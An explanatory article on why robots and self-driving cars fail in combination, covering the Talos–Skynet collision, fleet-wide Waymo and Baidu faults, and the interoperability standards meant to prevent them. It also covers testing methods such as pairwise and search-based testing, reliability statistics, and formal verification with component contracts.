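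At that moment, Skynet's planner found a clear path, and the car moved off at about 1.5 metres per second. The planner did not account for Talos, which was outside the lane Skynet had drawn for itself. Skynet's side-facing lidars could not measure Talos's speed, and Skynet began tracking Talos as a moving object only a second before the impact. Talos started emergency braking too late to avoid the collision, which only scraped both cars.

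According to Fletcher and colleagues, Talos would have passed safely if Skynet had stayed still, and would have given way if Skynet had moved faster than 3 metres per second.

The MIT team set the threshold that high because more of a building comes into view as a robot drives along, which can make the building appear to move. The team had also tried recognising vehicles directly, but in one earlier run the software briefly lost track of a waiting car, treated it as a new arrival when it reappeared, and sent Talos out of turn, much like the mistake in the Alice scenario. In response, MIT replaced vehicle recognition with the static and moving categories, and this fix contributed to the next fault.

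Neither team had tested its car against what the other car did, or had any particular reason to. Cornell's car reversed out of an empty junction, waited and crept forward because its software detected an obstacle that wasn't there. MIT's car overtook it inside the junction, partly because of the bug in MIT's map. The teams also had little chance to practise together, since nobody had run 11 full-size driverless cars at once before. The qualifying rounds had rewarded them for passing parked cars and merging quickly to escape oncoming traffic. The road was one-way at the junction where they collided, but both cars still hurried to get inside their lanes.

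MIT could have found its part of the problem without Cornell, though. Fletcher and colleagues list seven collisions or close calls between robots during the race, five of which involved Talos. In three of those five, including a collision with another team's car 90 minutes earlier, Talos's software treated a slowly moving car as a fixed obstacle. A person driving slowly in front of Talos might have exposed this weakness before the race.

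### Two polite robots in one aisle

Robots can also get stuck without touching. Suppose two robots from different makers meet head-on in a warehouse aisle that is wide enough for only one. Each has the rule "if a vehicle is in the way, wait for it to pass". Both stop, and neither will move until the other does. Computer scientists call this *deadlock*, a state in which every member of a group is waiting for another to act.

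Each maker may have tested its rule against forklifts driven by people and found that it worked, because a driver who gets tired of waiting will back up.

A time limit doesn't necessarily help. If both robots give up after ten seconds, reverse out of the aisle and try again, they will meet again. A random wait works better because the robots will usually act at different times. Suppose each robot picks a whole number of seconds from one to ten, and the first to finish waiting reverses while the other drives through. They will pick the same number one time in ten, and will do so three times in a row only once in a thousand. But the makers still need compatible rules. If one robot treats a reversing vehicle as a hazard and stays where it is, the other will come back and the standoff will resume.

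Defense Industry Daily's *DARPA Urban Challenge 2007* describes a jam during the race. Several vehicles had stopped at a junction. Skynet came up behind them, pulled out to pass and froze too.

Robots bought from a single maker can also jam this way, since identical robots may follow the same rule and wait for each other. California Insider's *Waymo Vehicle ‘Standoff’ in San Francisco Street Exposes a Weakness* describes two empty Waymo cars that touched on a congested dead-end street in December 2025 and stopped, blocking a third. But one company controls all three cars, so it can send staff or change the rule without negotiating with anyone.

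### Protocols for mixed fleets

Warehouse operators can resolve deadlocks more simply by putting one program in charge of all the robots. If the program can communicate with every make of robot, it can command one to back up.

Two German industry associations developed VDA 5050, an interface for this purpose. In the version published by VDA (2020), the car industry's association, a *master control* sends orders to each vehicle, which continuously reports its status. The master control calculates routes, directs traffic, decides when vehicles recharge, and detects and resolves deadlocks. In the aisle example, it would ideally hold one robot at the entrance until the other had left.

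The interface standardises messages, so the quality of traffic control depends on the master control that a warehouse buys. It also does not certify the robots, which must still meet local safety standards, as KIT's *What is the VDA 5050?* explains. In *Identifikation von Anforderungen und Potenzialen für neuartige standardisierte Schnittstellen für FTS*, Franke, Lünsch and colleagues call VDA 5050 a first approach and argue that vehicles, master controls and surrounding equipment need further interfaces. The associations have since extended VDA 5050. VDA describes version 3.0, released in April 2026, as a toolkit that a project can structure according to how autonomous its robots are.

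Open-RMF, an open-source framework built on ROS 2, leaves each fleet under its own manager. The managers post their robots' planned paths to a shared schedule, and if two paths conflict, the software negotiates which robot should change course. This works only for fleets that share their plans and can alter them.

A third approach is a common language that any robot or fleet manager can use. ISO (2026), the international standards body, published ISO 21423 on 14 October 2026, after several years as a proposal. It sets requirements for communication between industrial mobile robots, their fleet managers and equipment such as lifts and automatic doors. It contains no safety requirements and does not cover navigation. It excludes public roads and is meant for workplaces that the public does not normally enter, so it would not have applied to Talos and Skynet or to a delivery robot on a pavement.

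ISO 21423 grew out of a 2021 standard from the American robotics organisation MassRobotics. Robots using that protocol share their location, speed, direction, health and availability for tasks, according to TechNewsWorld's *Robotics Framework Aims to Prevent Conflicts in Shared Spaces*. Andrew Singletary, who runs the robot-safety company 3Laws, leads a group that wants to add *intent*, meaning what a robot is trying to do. A robot working in a narrow space could signal whether it will move shortly, so that another robot can either wait or take a different route.

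The 2007 collision shows why intent matters. If Skynet had broadcast its speed, Talos could have detected that it was moving as soon as it set off, but until then Skynet would have reported a speed of zero, just as a parked car would. A message that Skynet was trying to complete a turn would have given Talos a reason to stay back. People usually get this information by looking at each other, but DARPA's traffic drivers could not make eye contact with the robots and watched their front wheels instead. Fletcher and colleagues also favoured broadcasting intent, but warned that some vehicles would lack the equipment and others would send inaccurate data.

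### One fault in thousands of cars

When Talos and Skynet collided, each car had its own faults. But in a fleet of identical robots, any fault in the shared software is present in every robot.

On 11 December 2023, a Waymo car in Phoenix hit a pickup truck that was being towed backwards at an angle across two lanes. The tow truck drove on, and a few minutes later a second Waymo car hit the same pickup. Waymo's *Voluntary recall of our previous software* (2024) explains that the software predicted the pickup's motion incorrectly because the two trucks faced different directions. Nobody was hurt, and Waymo updated its fleet between 20 December and 12 January.

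Two collisions in a few minutes would be very unlikely if the cars' mistakes were independent. Suppose each car had a 1% chance of misjudging an oddly towed truck. Two cars with unrelated software would both misjudge it one time in 10,000. If they share software and the truck's angle causes the mistake, the second car will almost certainly misjudge it whenever the first does, so both will do so about one time in 100.

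Cars can also fail together because they rely on the same outside systems or staff. On 20 December 2025, a power cut affected nearly a third of San Francisco and turned off its traffic lights. Waymo's cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, but they sometimes ask remote staff to confirm that it is safe to go. According to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals, but the requests created a backlog, and some cars waited long enough to add to the congestion. Waymo had set up these checks when its fleet was smaller.

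A backlog like this can grow quickly. Suppose remote staff can answer 60 requests a minute and receive 20 a minute on an ordinary day. If a power cut raises the number to 90, the queue will grow by 30 every minute. After ten minutes, 300 cars will be waiting, and the last will wait five minutes for an answer. Each car's request is reasonable, and a test with one car would find nothing wrong.

The resulting jam can also be difficult to clear. Stanford's Center for Internet and Society points out that some robotaxis were blocking others, so staff might have needed to move particular cars first. That is hard if the software and the remote staff treat each car as independent.

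In a larger stoppage, at least 100 of Baidu's Apollo Go robotaxis stopped in the road in Wuhan, China, on 31 March 2026. Reuters' *Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan caused by 'system failure', police say* (2026) gives the official explanation, which does not identify the faulty component. Caixin Global (2026) reports that the suspected failure triggered safety stops, and that Baidu had more than 1,000 of the cars in the city. Some passengers were stuck for up to two hours (Gioino, 2026). Stopping may be sensible for one faulty car on a quiet street, but much less so for a hundred cars at once, some of them on elevated roads.

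Waymo's most persistent fleet-wide problem was on freeways. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), which Waymo submitted to the US road-safety regulator, describes six times in April 2026 when cars in Phoenix drove past ramp-closure signs into construction zones. On 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into lanes under construction. The software had either failed to recognise the construction zone or given too much weight to avoiding other hazards. The report covered 3,871 vehicles, and Waymo estimated that all of them had the defect.

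By the end of June, Waymo had updated every car that could operate without a driver and had returned to freeways. Rivers (2026) reports in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* that Waymo's cars were then involved in eight more closed-lane incidents between 1 October and 6 November, and three more on 9 November. California barred the company from the state's freeways on 11 November. Waymo later issued a recall covering 4,488 vehicles, apparently its entire fleet, and kept them off freeways while it worked on a lasting fix. It reported no collisions or injuries from these 11 incidents.

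A maker can update its whole fleet within weeks, which is an advantage over a mixture of robots from many makers, but an inadequate fix also reaches every car.

These events do not show that Waymo's cars are more dangerous than human drivers. Waymo says its cars are involved in 95% fewer serious crashes, a figure Rivers also reports. But an average rate does not show whether failures happen together. If 1,000 cars each break down on one random day in 1,000, a city will have about one stranded car a day. If a shared fault instead stops all 1,000 cars on the same day, once every 1,000 days, the average is the same, but the city has a much harder problem.

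### Who could test the combination?

A company with a fleet of identical robots can best test how they behave together, because it has all the software and can simulate hundreds of copies at once. Waymo could in principle have rehearsed a citywide power cut with its own cars and remote staff before December 2025. The difficulty was thinking of the scenario and repeating the test as the fleet grew.

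A warehouse owner or a hired integrator can test the robots the owner has bought. Industry associations can help by testing many makes together. VDA reports that in a 2021 trial called the AGV Mesh-Up, vehicles from six manufacturers ran under a seventh company's control system. The trial showed that the interface could work across makes, but it could not cover every combination. Robotics and Automation News (2021) cites an estimate of more than 270 vendors of mobile warehouse robots and similar vehicles, and even one model from each of 270 vendors would make 36,315 pairs.

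On public streets, no organisation has the owner's role. On 27 December 2024, a Waymo car turning right in Los Angeles hit one of Serve Robotics' delivery robots at 4 mph. TechCrunch's *A Waymo robotaxi and a Serve delivery robot collided in Los Angeles* (2024) reports that Waymo's software had classified the robot as an inanimate object, though the car did brake hard. The robot was under remote supervision at the time, and neither vehicle was damaged. The two companies could agree to test their robots together, but each would also need a similar agreement with every other company whose robots use the same streets.

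Regulators could require such tests. Philip Koopman, who analysed the Cruise accident, argued after the San Francisco power cut that regulators should demand proof that robotaxis can handle an earthquake, according to Insurance Journal's *Waymo’s San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises* (2025). California has since required Waymo to show that its cars can respond safely to construction zones, emergency vehicles and other road situations before they return to the state's freeways, as ABC News' *Waymo driverless cars barred from California freeways following series of troubling incidents* (2026) reports. Those conditions do not specifically mention robots from other companies.

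Any joint test would also go out of date. Waymo can update its whole fleet's software in about two weeks, and another company whose robots had passed a test with the old version would have to repeat the test with the new one.

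## How much can testing tell about the whole robot?

Engineers usually test a robot in stages, starting with single pieces of code and ending with the complete machine in the place where it will work. Later stages can expose faults that earlier ones cannot. For example, the delivery robot with two guards judders when a kerb is close ahead and a child is close behind, even though each of its features works alone. But each later test costs more, so engineers run fewer of them.

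### From one function to a real pavement

A *unit test* runs one small piece of code, such as a function, and compares its output with the expected output. A tester might give the kerb guard a distance of 40 centimetres and check that it commands the motor to reverse. Unit tests are quick and catch ordinary programming mistakes, such as a wrong sign in a wheel controller. But both guards would pass all their unit tests. A unit test also misses any mistaken assumption that went into the test. The program that reported Mars Climate Orbiter's thruster firings in the wrong units could have passed a test whose expected values were in the same wrong units.

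An *integration test* runs several components together, such as a few ROS nodes. *Before Autonomy Takes Control* (Chur, Santos de Moura and colleagues, 2026), a review of 247 papers on testing robots, lists the faults that these tests commonly find, including mismatched message types, conflicts over shared resources, and *race conditions*, where the result depends on which of two events happens first. An integration test would quickly show that a lidar driver and a mapping node use different topic names. It would show the conflict between the two guards only if the tester simulated a nearby kerb and a nearby person at the same time.

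In *simulation*, a computer model replaces the robot's body and surroundings, so the complete software can run without endangering anyone. *Txt2Sce* (2025) describes simulated tests of Autoware, an open-source package for self-driving cars. Autoware occasionally failed to set off even though it had a valid path, because its planning and control components were badly coordinated. On a wet road, the control software applied high throttle and a large steering angle together. The front wheels slipped and the car did not move, a failure that would not have appeared in a simulation without a model of tyre grip.

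A simulator includes only what its developers model. If they leave out how far a car tilts when it brakes, a simulated Alice will keep the waiting cars in view and take its turn correctly. Chur and colleagues list friction, sensor noise, mechanical wear and pedestrian behaviour among the things that simulators represent poorly. Engineers call the difference between simulation and the real world the *simulation-reality gap*. In earlier studies, the same test also had different outcomes when researchers repeated it or moved it to another simulator. Sorokin, Biagiola and Stocco (2025) cite these studies in *Simulator Ensembles for Trustworthy Autonomous Driving Testing* and propose testing with several simulators.

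*Hardware-in-the-loop* testing connects the robot's real computer, and sometimes other real parts, to a simulated world. The computer receives simulated sensor data and sends its commands back to the simulator. These tests expose delays on the real processor and let engineers introduce faults deliberately. *FaultGene* (2026) describes tests in which self-driving software lost some of its camera pictures. As more pictures went missing, the software's success rate fell faster when it was overtaking than when it was following another car or taking a large curve. Preparing each type of fault takes engineers an estimated 12 hours by hand, while the paper's AI tool takes 10 minutes. A test that dropped a single picture might have exposed the timestamp error before Ingenuity's sixth flight. On the delivery robot, such a test would show how the two guards' commands interleave.

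A *field test* runs the complete robot in a real place, so it can reveal effects that nobody thought to model. But field tests are slow and expensive, and they may never include rare combinations of events. Uber's cars, for example, had driven the Tempe route many times before the fatal crash.

### Ten roboticists and nine difficulties

For *A Study on Challenges of Testing Robotic Systems*, Afzal, Le Goues and colleagues (2020) interviewed 12 people at 11 companies and institutions to learn how engineers test robots in practice, but left out two who turned out to work on other kinds of software. The remaining ten described 12 testing practices. They ran unit, simulation and field tests, replayed recorded sensor data, measured performance, checked hardware, tried extreme conditions, tested against official standards and planned field tests around a list of requirements. To keep up with changes,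 they also rebuilt and retested software automatically, checked that new versions had not broken old functions, and maintained the tests themselves.

The interviews also revealed nine difficulties.

| Difficulty | Example from the interviews |
|---|---|
| Unpredictable situations | At −30°C, a robot's hardware produced unexpected sensor data |
| Engineering effort | Testing a small piece of code took gigabytes of lidar data |
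| Attitudes to testing | Sponsors and clients wanted quick delivery and discouraged time spent on tests |
| Coordination and documentation | One engineer had to test another company's component without any documentation |
| Cost | One test team received tens to hundreds of requests a day and had a limited number of robots |
| Complex surroundings | Three engineers had trouble reproducing bugs they had found in the field |
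| Deciding what is correct | Checking a camera's measurements required a second, extremely expensive way to measure the same thing |
| Joining software and hardware | Battery limits mattered only once the software ran on the robot |
| Distrust of simulation | Five engineers thought simulators were not realistic enough for testing |

All ten knew the theoretical benefits of simulation, but few used it for testing. One engineer thought simulation was the best way to test some of the company's software, "but we don't. We test in the real-world." Another doubted that simulation would reveal the bugs they found in the field. That doubt may be too strong, because Afzal and colleagues cite earlier research suggesting that simulators could have reproduced many real robot bugs.

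Ten interviews cannot show how common each difficulty is. Simulators have probably improved since 2020, but some of the complaints persist. *LLM-Agents Driven Automated Simulation Testing and Analysis of small Uncrewed Aerial Systems* (2025) reports interviews with four drone developers about an AI tool that wrote test scenarios. The developers found the scenarios realistic but said that current drone simulators could not run such complex ones directly. One added that a drone records hundreds of data streams, which are hard to analyse when something goes wrong.

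Several of the engineers in Afzal and colleagues' study had seen parts work separately and then fail together. Yet Chur and colleagues found only seven papers about integration tests, compared with 43 about simulation and 41 about field-based testing. These counts measure how much research there is on each method, not how much engineers use it. Most of the engineers in Afzal and colleagues' study wrote unit tests, for example, but Chur and colleagues found only three papers about them. The selection of papers also depended partly on judgment. Two of the reviewers independently screened the same 60 titles and agreed on only half, so the team rejected only obviously irrelevant titles at that stage.

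Chur and colleagues worry that testing mainly at the end makes faults hard to locate. If a failure first appears in the complete robot, its cause could be in any component or connection between components. A team that has already tested its perception and planning nodes together has fewer possible causes to check.

### Did the robot do the right thing?

An automatic test needs a rule for deciding whether the robot passed. Software engineers call this rule an *oracle*, and for robots it is often hard to write. Afzal and colleagues give the example of a robot that stops 5 centimetres from its destination. Since no robot stops at exactly the right point, somebody has to decide how large an error is acceptable. Several actions may also be correct. For example, a delivery robot that meets a pedestrian can go left, go right or wait.

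Engineers can state properties that must always hold instead of specifying the robot's exact behaviour. In an example from Chur and colleagues, a restaurant robot must never exceed 0.8 metres per second, and whenever it reports that a delivery has started, it must later report that the delivery was completed or failed. A program can then try many inputs and look for a violation.

Testers can also compare two runs. *Testing Autonomous Driving Systems* (2025) proposes repeating a test with extra vehicles that should not affect a self-driving car's decision, such as another car behind one that is already approaching. If the decision changes, something is wrong, even if the tester does not know which decision was right.

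Both methods depend on what somebody thought to check. Suppose the delivery robot shakes in place at the kerb without touching anyone. A test that checks only for speeding and contact with people would pass it.

### Every pair in eight tests

Even with a good oracle, engineers must choose which situations to test. Twenty features that can each be on or off have more than a million combinations. *Pairwise testing* requires only that, for any two features, the tests include both on, both off, and each one on while the other is off. Twenty features form 190 pairs with four settings each, or 760 settings in total. Each test covers one setting from every pair, so covering them all takes far fewer than 760 tests.

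Eight tests are enough. Lawrence, Kacker and colleagues (2011), in *A Survey of Binary Covering Arrays*, describe how to construct them:

1. In test 1, turn every feature off.
2. In tests 2 to 8, turn each feature on in exactly four of the seven tests. There are 35 ways to choose four tests from seven, so all 20 features can have different choices.

Any two features are both off in test 1. Each feature is on in four of the seven later tests, and two sets of four out of seven must overlap, so any two features are both on in at least one test. The two sets are different but the same size, so each feature is also on in some test where the other is off. Seven tests in total would not be enough, because this method would then cover only 15 features, and Lawrence and colleagues show that no other method covers more.

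These eight tests can miss a conflict between three features. Suppose the kerb guard is on in tests 2, 3, 4 and 5, the crowding guard in tests 2, 3, 6 and 7, and a night mode in tests 4, 5, 6 and 7. Each pair is on together in two tests, but no test has all three on.

Covering every combination of settings for every three of the 20 on/off features takes at least 16 tests. The tests with a given feature off must cover every combination for each pair of the other 19, which takes eight tests, and the tests with it on must do the same. That minimum is still far below the roughly one million tests needed to cover every combination of all 20.

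NIST, the US standards institute, reports in *Combinatorial Methods for Trust and Assurance* that most failures in its studies of software in general depended on one or two conditions. Progressively fewer depended on more, and nearly all depended on six or fewer. For self-driving cars, NIST's *Autonomous Systems* gives the example of a fatal crash that involved a white truck, a brightly lit sky, and the truck's height and angle. Pairwise tests, which cover every pair of conditions, might never have combined all four.

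Klück, Li and colleagues (2023), in *An empirical comparison of combinatorial testing and search-based testing*, tried this approach on two prototype emergency-braking systems in simulation. The test conditions described the car's surroundings, with one to three other vehicles and up to two pedestrians. Random tests sometimes missed types of fault on the researchers' list. Tests that covered every combination of three conditions found them all, but how many faults the list left out is unknown.

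The choice of conditions can matter more than how many of them the tests combine. A list of the delivery robot's features is not enough to expose the conflict at the kerb. If both guards are always enabled and the tester adds "kerb close ahead" and "person close behind", pairwise tests will include the dangerous case. The tester also has to choose a distance for "close", and at 60 centimetres neither guard reacts. The list will probably omit the delay between the two guards' commands, which can have any value.

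### Searching for a conflict

Distances, speeds and delays vary continuously, so some testers let a program search for dangerous values. In *Testing Autonomous Cars for Feature Interaction Failures using Many-Objective Search*, Ben Abdessalem, Panichella and colleagues (2018) applied such a search to two versions of a self-driving system from the company IEE. Each version had four features: cruise control, traffic sign recognition, pedestrian protection and emergency braking. IEE's engineers had already written a different set of rules for each version to resolve the conflicts they knew about.

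The search began with simulated scenarios containing a car ahead, a pedestrian, a traffic sign and some amount of fog. It ran each scenario, scored how close the car came to a failure and kept the most promising ones. It then combined these, made small random changes to their numbers and ran the new scenarios. A scenario counted as a feature interaction failure if the complete system broke a safety requirement that the feature responsible for it met when running alone.

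Ben Abdessalem and colleagues compared three ways of scoring the scenarios. The simplest rewarded a scenario for making the software use branches of the conflict rules that earlier scenarios had not used. The second also rewarded coming close to breaking a safety requirement. The third added a reward for cases in which the rules unsafely overrode a feature's command. The table gives the average number of failures each found in 12 hours, over 20 searches.

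| What the search rewarded | Version 1 | Version 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Using new branches of the rules | 0.4 | 1.8 |
| Branches and near-violations | 2.1 | 2.8 |
| Branches, near-violations and unsafe overriding | 5.9 | 7.2 |

All three searches ran every branch of the code for the rules, but the simplest one still missed most of the failures. Companies often measure how much of their code the tests run, but this result suggests that the measure reveals little about conflicts between features.

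Ben Abdessalem and colleagues showed four randomly chosen failures to IEE's experts. The experts had not known about any of them, agreed that interactions between features had caused all four, and identified rule changes that would prevent them. This is good evidence that the method finds real design faults. The method does not test for faults in the finished software, such as messages arriving late, because the search ran on models that engineers build before writing the software. The searches found almost nothing new after about ten hours, which could mean that few failures were left or that the method could not find the others.

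Later research has extended the method. *Automated repair of feature interaction failures* describes a program that changes faulty code automatically, starting with the most severe failures. *Automatic Testing of Interacting Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) notes that most methods still test one car at a time. It describes a search that makes several self-driving cars interact to find collisions that tests of a single car would miss. Such a search might have found the combination of cautious and impatient driving that led Talos and Skynet to collide.

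Searches work best if scenarios become steadily more dangerous as they approach a failure, which is not always the case. In *Testing Autonomous Driving Systems*, researchers tested eight self-driving programs and found some safety failures in situations that were not among the most critical. One program, Apollo, had such failures in 3.9% of its lane-change tests. A search that favours near-collisions could miss these cases, whereas combinatorial tests cover the possible scenarios more evenly. Klück and colleagues also concluded that the two methods complement each other.

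### Three million hours without a failure

Finding and fixing ten faults does not show how many remain. To estimate how often a robot will fail, engineers can run it for a long time and count its failures. If failures happen independently and at a constant average rate of λ per hour, the chance of seeing none in T hours is e^(−λT), which makes it easy to calculate how long the robot must run.

Suppose a company wants to show, with 95% confidence, that its robot fails less than once per million hours. The test has to be long enough that a robot failing exactly once per million hours would have at most a 5% chance of completing it without a failure:

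e^(−T/1,000,000) ≤ 0.05

T ≥ 1,000,000 × ln 20 ≈ 3,000,000 hours

One robot running day and night would need about 342 years. A fleet of 2,000 robots, about as many as Serve Robotics had deployed by the end of 2025, would need 150 days at ten hours a day. If one failure occurs during testing, the total rises to about 4.7 million hours. The target is not especially strict, since the same fleet would still have about seven failures a year at one failure per million hours.

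A large fleet can therefore collect this evidence, but only after thousands of robots are among the public. Klück and colleagues call it infeasible to test self-driving cars by driving hundreds of millions of accident-free kilometres, and point out that such testing has led to fatal accidents.

The test hours also have to resemble the robot's future use. Klück and colleagues note that public roads mostly present everyday situations. If all 2,000 robots run in one city from May to September, they may complete three million hours without encountering ice. Their failures may not be independent, since a single power cut could affect them all. A failure is also counted only if a person or program notices it.

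### After an update

The three million hours apply to one version of the robot, so if the company replaces the planner, the count restarts at zero. A fleet of 2,000 robots that gets new software every two weeks accumulates only 280,000 hours on each version. If no robot fails in that time, the company can be 95% confident only that the failure rate is below about one in 93,000 hours.

Discarding all the earlier evidence because the display changed colour would be wasteful, but to keep it, the company needs a reason to think that the change does not affect the rest of the robot. Sometimes a proof can show this. Often the only reason is that the interfaces are unchanged, which is weak because a new planner that publishes the same messages may still use more processor time and delay the braking software.

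Even a small doubt about an update matters when the target failure rate is so low. Suppose the old version met the target, and there is a 1% chance that the update added a fault that causes a failure every 1,000 hours. Averaged over both possibilities, the update adds one failure per 100,000 hours, which is ten times the target.

A short test removes most of that risk. If the new version runs for 3,000 hours without a failure, the chance that it has such a fault falls from 1% to about 0.05%, and the added risk falls to about one failure in two million hours. The fleet could run those hours in an afternoon. But the same test would have a 97% chance of missing a new fault that causes a failure every 100,000 hours. Old evidence combined with a short new test can therefore rule out frequent new faults, but not rare ones.

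Companies can also feed sensor data recorded on earlier trips to new software and check its response, a practice that Afzal and colleagues found popular. Replay uses real data and costs little, but the recorded data cannot change in response to what the new software does. If a new planner for Alice braked harder than the old one, the car would tilt more, but the recorded lidar scans would still show the view from a car that had tilted less.

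A simulated world can react to the robot, and a company can run many copies of it. Ten thousand copies running at normal speed would complete three million hours in less than two weeks. However, those hours put a limit only on the rate of failures that the simulator can reproduce, and the robot's total failure rate also includes failures that it can't. To judge what share of failures the simulator can't reproduce, the company can recreate failures that its robots have had on the street and count how many also happen in simulation. That requires a good record of the robots' operation, including failures that hurt nobody.

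## Can the combined behaviour be proved correct?

A robot can meet more situations than anyone could test one at a time, but a proof can cover every situation included in a model of the robot. Engineers write the model and a requirement in a mathematical language, then use software to prove that the modelled robot can never break the requirement. Computer scientists call such techniques *formal methods*, and the two best known are model checking and theorem proving.

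### Checking every state

A *model checker* is a program that automatically searches the states a model can reach. A *state* is a full description of the model at one moment, including where the robot is and what each of its programs is doing. The model checker starts from the initial state, works out every state that could come next, and repeats this for each new state until it finds no more. If any state breaks the requirement, it prints the steps that lead there.

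Model checking would quickly find the conflict between the delivery robot's kerb guard and crowding guard. The model needs to record only whether a kerb is close ahead and whether a person is close behind, which makes four states. In one of them, the guards send opposite commands. The search checks all four states, so it would reach that one however rarely it occurs on a real pavement. But an engineer would still have to think of including the person in the model.

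Larger models quickly become unmanageable. Suppose a model places the robot on a grid of 100 by 100 squares, facing one of eight directions at one of five speeds. The robot then has 400,000 possible states. A pedestrian modelled in the same way also has 400,000, and the model checker has to consider every combination of the robot's state and the pedestrian's.

| What the model contains | Joint states | Time at a million states per second |
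|---|---|---|
| Robot | 400,000 | 0.4 seconds |
| Robot and one pedestrian | 160 billion | about 44 hours |
| Robot and two pedestrians | 64 quadrillion | about 2,000 years |

Computer scientists call this growth *state explosion*. Good model checkers can treat many similar states as one, so they do better than the table suggests. But the table leaves out the robot's software, whose queues, timers and settings multiply the number of states again.

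*Formal Specification and Verification of Autonomous Robotic Systems* (Luckcuck, Farrell and colleagues, 2018) surveys 63 papers, about half of which used model checking. It suggests that model checking is popular because it is automatic and easy to explain to people with no training in formal methods. One of the papers, about a home robot assistant, reported needing 10,000 megabytes of memory to check each safety property. Many laptops now have that much, but adding one component with ten states could multiply the requirement by ten.

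For a swarm of identical robots, engineers can shrink the model by recording how many robots are in each state instead of which ones. This does not help with the components of a single robot, because parts such as the camera driver and the route planner have almost nothing in common.

### Proving a formula

*Theorem proving* uses logical reasoning instead of a search. For example, the earlier stopping-distance formula, vt + v²/2a, gave 1.6 metres for one speed, reaction time and braking rate. Algebra shows that a robot that goes no faster, reacts no later and brakes at least as hard always stops within that distance, so one argument covers infinitely many cases. Engineers write such arguments in a language that lets a program check every step.

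According to a survey by Luckcuck and colleagues, Mitsch and colleagues used a theorem prover called KeYmaera to show that a ground robot would not hit stationary or moving obstacles. They later extended the proof to robots with imperfect sensors. But only three of the 63 papers surveyed used theorem proving, probably because the tools took more skill to use.

The choice of technique can also affect how closely the model resembles the robot. *A Compositional Approach to Verifying Modular Robotic Systems* (Luckcuck, Farrell and colleagues, 2022) describes an earlier project on an inspection rover, in which a model checker could not verify the route planner on any grid larger than 4 by 4. The researchers switched to a proof-based tool and verified the planner for grids of every size, but they had to simplify the planner to do it.

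### Dividing up a stopping distance

Both techniques need a model, and when many teams build a robot, there may be nobody who could write a model of the whole. *Contracts* let each team verify its own part instead. A contract is an assumption about a component's inputs and surroundings, and a guarantee about what the component will do if the assumption holds. The integrator can then use the contracts alone to work out how the robot behaves.

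Suppose a delivery robot travels at 2 metres per second and has to stop within 2 metres when an obstacle comes into view. Four teams make the following guarantees.

| Component | Guarantee | Contribution to stopping distance |
|---|---|---|
| Perception | reports an obstacle within 0.2 seconds | 0.4 m |
| Planning | commands the brakes within 0.1 seconds of the report | 0.2 m |
| Brakes | slow the robot by at least 2 m/s² on dry pavement | 1.0 m |
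| Localisation | gives the position to within 0.1 metres | 0.1 m |

The robot needs 1.7 metres, which leaves 0.3 metres to spare.

The perception team then develops a more accurate detector that takes 0.5 seconds. It passes all the team's accuracy tests and publishes the same type of message as the old one, so the robot starts normally. But the robot now travels a metre before the detection of an obstacle reaches its planner, and the stopping distance rises to 2.3 metres. In the worst case, the robot will still be moving at about 1.1 metres per second when it reaches the obstacle.

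A contract on delay would have exposed the problem before anyone installed the detector. If perception takes t seconds and the other guarantees stay the same, the robot stops in time only if

2(t + 0.1) + 1.0 + 0.1 ≤ 2

t ≤ 0.35 seconds

The perception team can compare its detector with this limit without having the rest of the robot. *Contract-Based Agentic Systems Engineering* (2026) gives the general form of the calculation, called the *quotient*. Given contracts for the whole system and for the existing parts, the quotient is the least demanding contract the missing part can have.

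*Contract-Based Decomposition of Temporal Logic Specifications for Networked Systems under Arbitrary Partitions* (2026) gives an exact rule for replacing one component with another. It treats the assumption A and guarantee G as sets of possible behaviours. A contract (A₂, G₂) *refines* (A₁, G₁), and can safely take its place, if A₂ contains A₁ and G₂ lies within G₁. The new component must therefore work in at least the same conditions and guarantee at least as much. The old detector qualifies because every report that arrives within 0.2 seconds also arrives within 0.35. The new one takes 0.5 seconds, so it does not qualify.

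The company could buy a faster computer, or use the new detector and lower the robot's top speed to 1.8 metres per second, which reduces the stopping distance to 1.99 metres. The contract does not determine which option the company should choose.

Contracts don't remove the need for an integrator either. The original robot had 0.15 seconds of delay to spare. If the perception and planning teams each use all of it, the total delay becomes 0.6 seconds and the stopping distance is 2.3 metres again. The integrator has to decide which team may use the spare time. The integrator also has to reserve enough of the processor for the detector, since a detector that takes 0.35 seconds on an idle computer may take longer on a busy one.

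### A rover in a nuclear store

In a 2022 paper, Luckcuck and colleagues describe a way to use contracts with ROS and try it on a simulated rover. The rover visits 12 waypoints in a nuclear waste store, measures the radiation at each, and leaves if the level is dangerous.

The researchers started from the diagram of nodes that ROS generates automatically. They simplified it by hand to four nodes, wrote a contract for each, and combined the contracts using a few rules of logic. For two nodes in a row, the rule is:

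If A₁ eventually leads to G₁, G₁ implies A₂, and A₂ eventually leads to G₂, then A₁ eventually leads to G₂.

The researchers derived a property of the whole system. If the rover has a single valid position and the radiation reading is not negative, the agent, which is the program that makes the rover's decisions, will eventually do what its contract requires. This holds only if each node meets its own contract, which the researchers checked in four ways.

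| Node | What it has to do | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Localisation | give one position at a time | reading the code |
| Navigation | reach the commanded position | 47 simulated runs |
| Agent | choose whether to inspect, move on or leave | model checking |
| Radiation sensor | label each reading green, orange or red | proof by hand |

Mixing methods like this is practical, because a proof would be excessive for some nodes and impossible for others. But the conclusion about the whole rover is only as reliable as the weakest evidence. In the navigation runs, the rover stopped 21.4 centimetres from its goal on average. This was within the researchers' tolerance of 25 centimetres, and they concluded that the node met its contract, even though the worst run ended 43 centimetres away. The reported standard deviation of 4 millimetres must be a mistake, since the best and worst runs alone would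 make it nearly 4 centimetres.

The agent's verification shows how a program can satisfy a badly worded property. The researchers first checked that whenever the rover reached a waypoint, it would eventually carry out an inspection. They realised that a rover could skip waypoint 4 and still satisfy this property by inspecting waypoint 5, so they added a version that also checked the agent's record of the waypoints it had inspected.

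The published contract may also differ from what the rover's users want. One written requirement is that the rover should inspect each waypoint unless the radiation there is red, but the contract sends the rover to the exit if the level is orange. Model checking can show that the agent follows its contract, but deciding between the contract and the requirement is a matter of validation.

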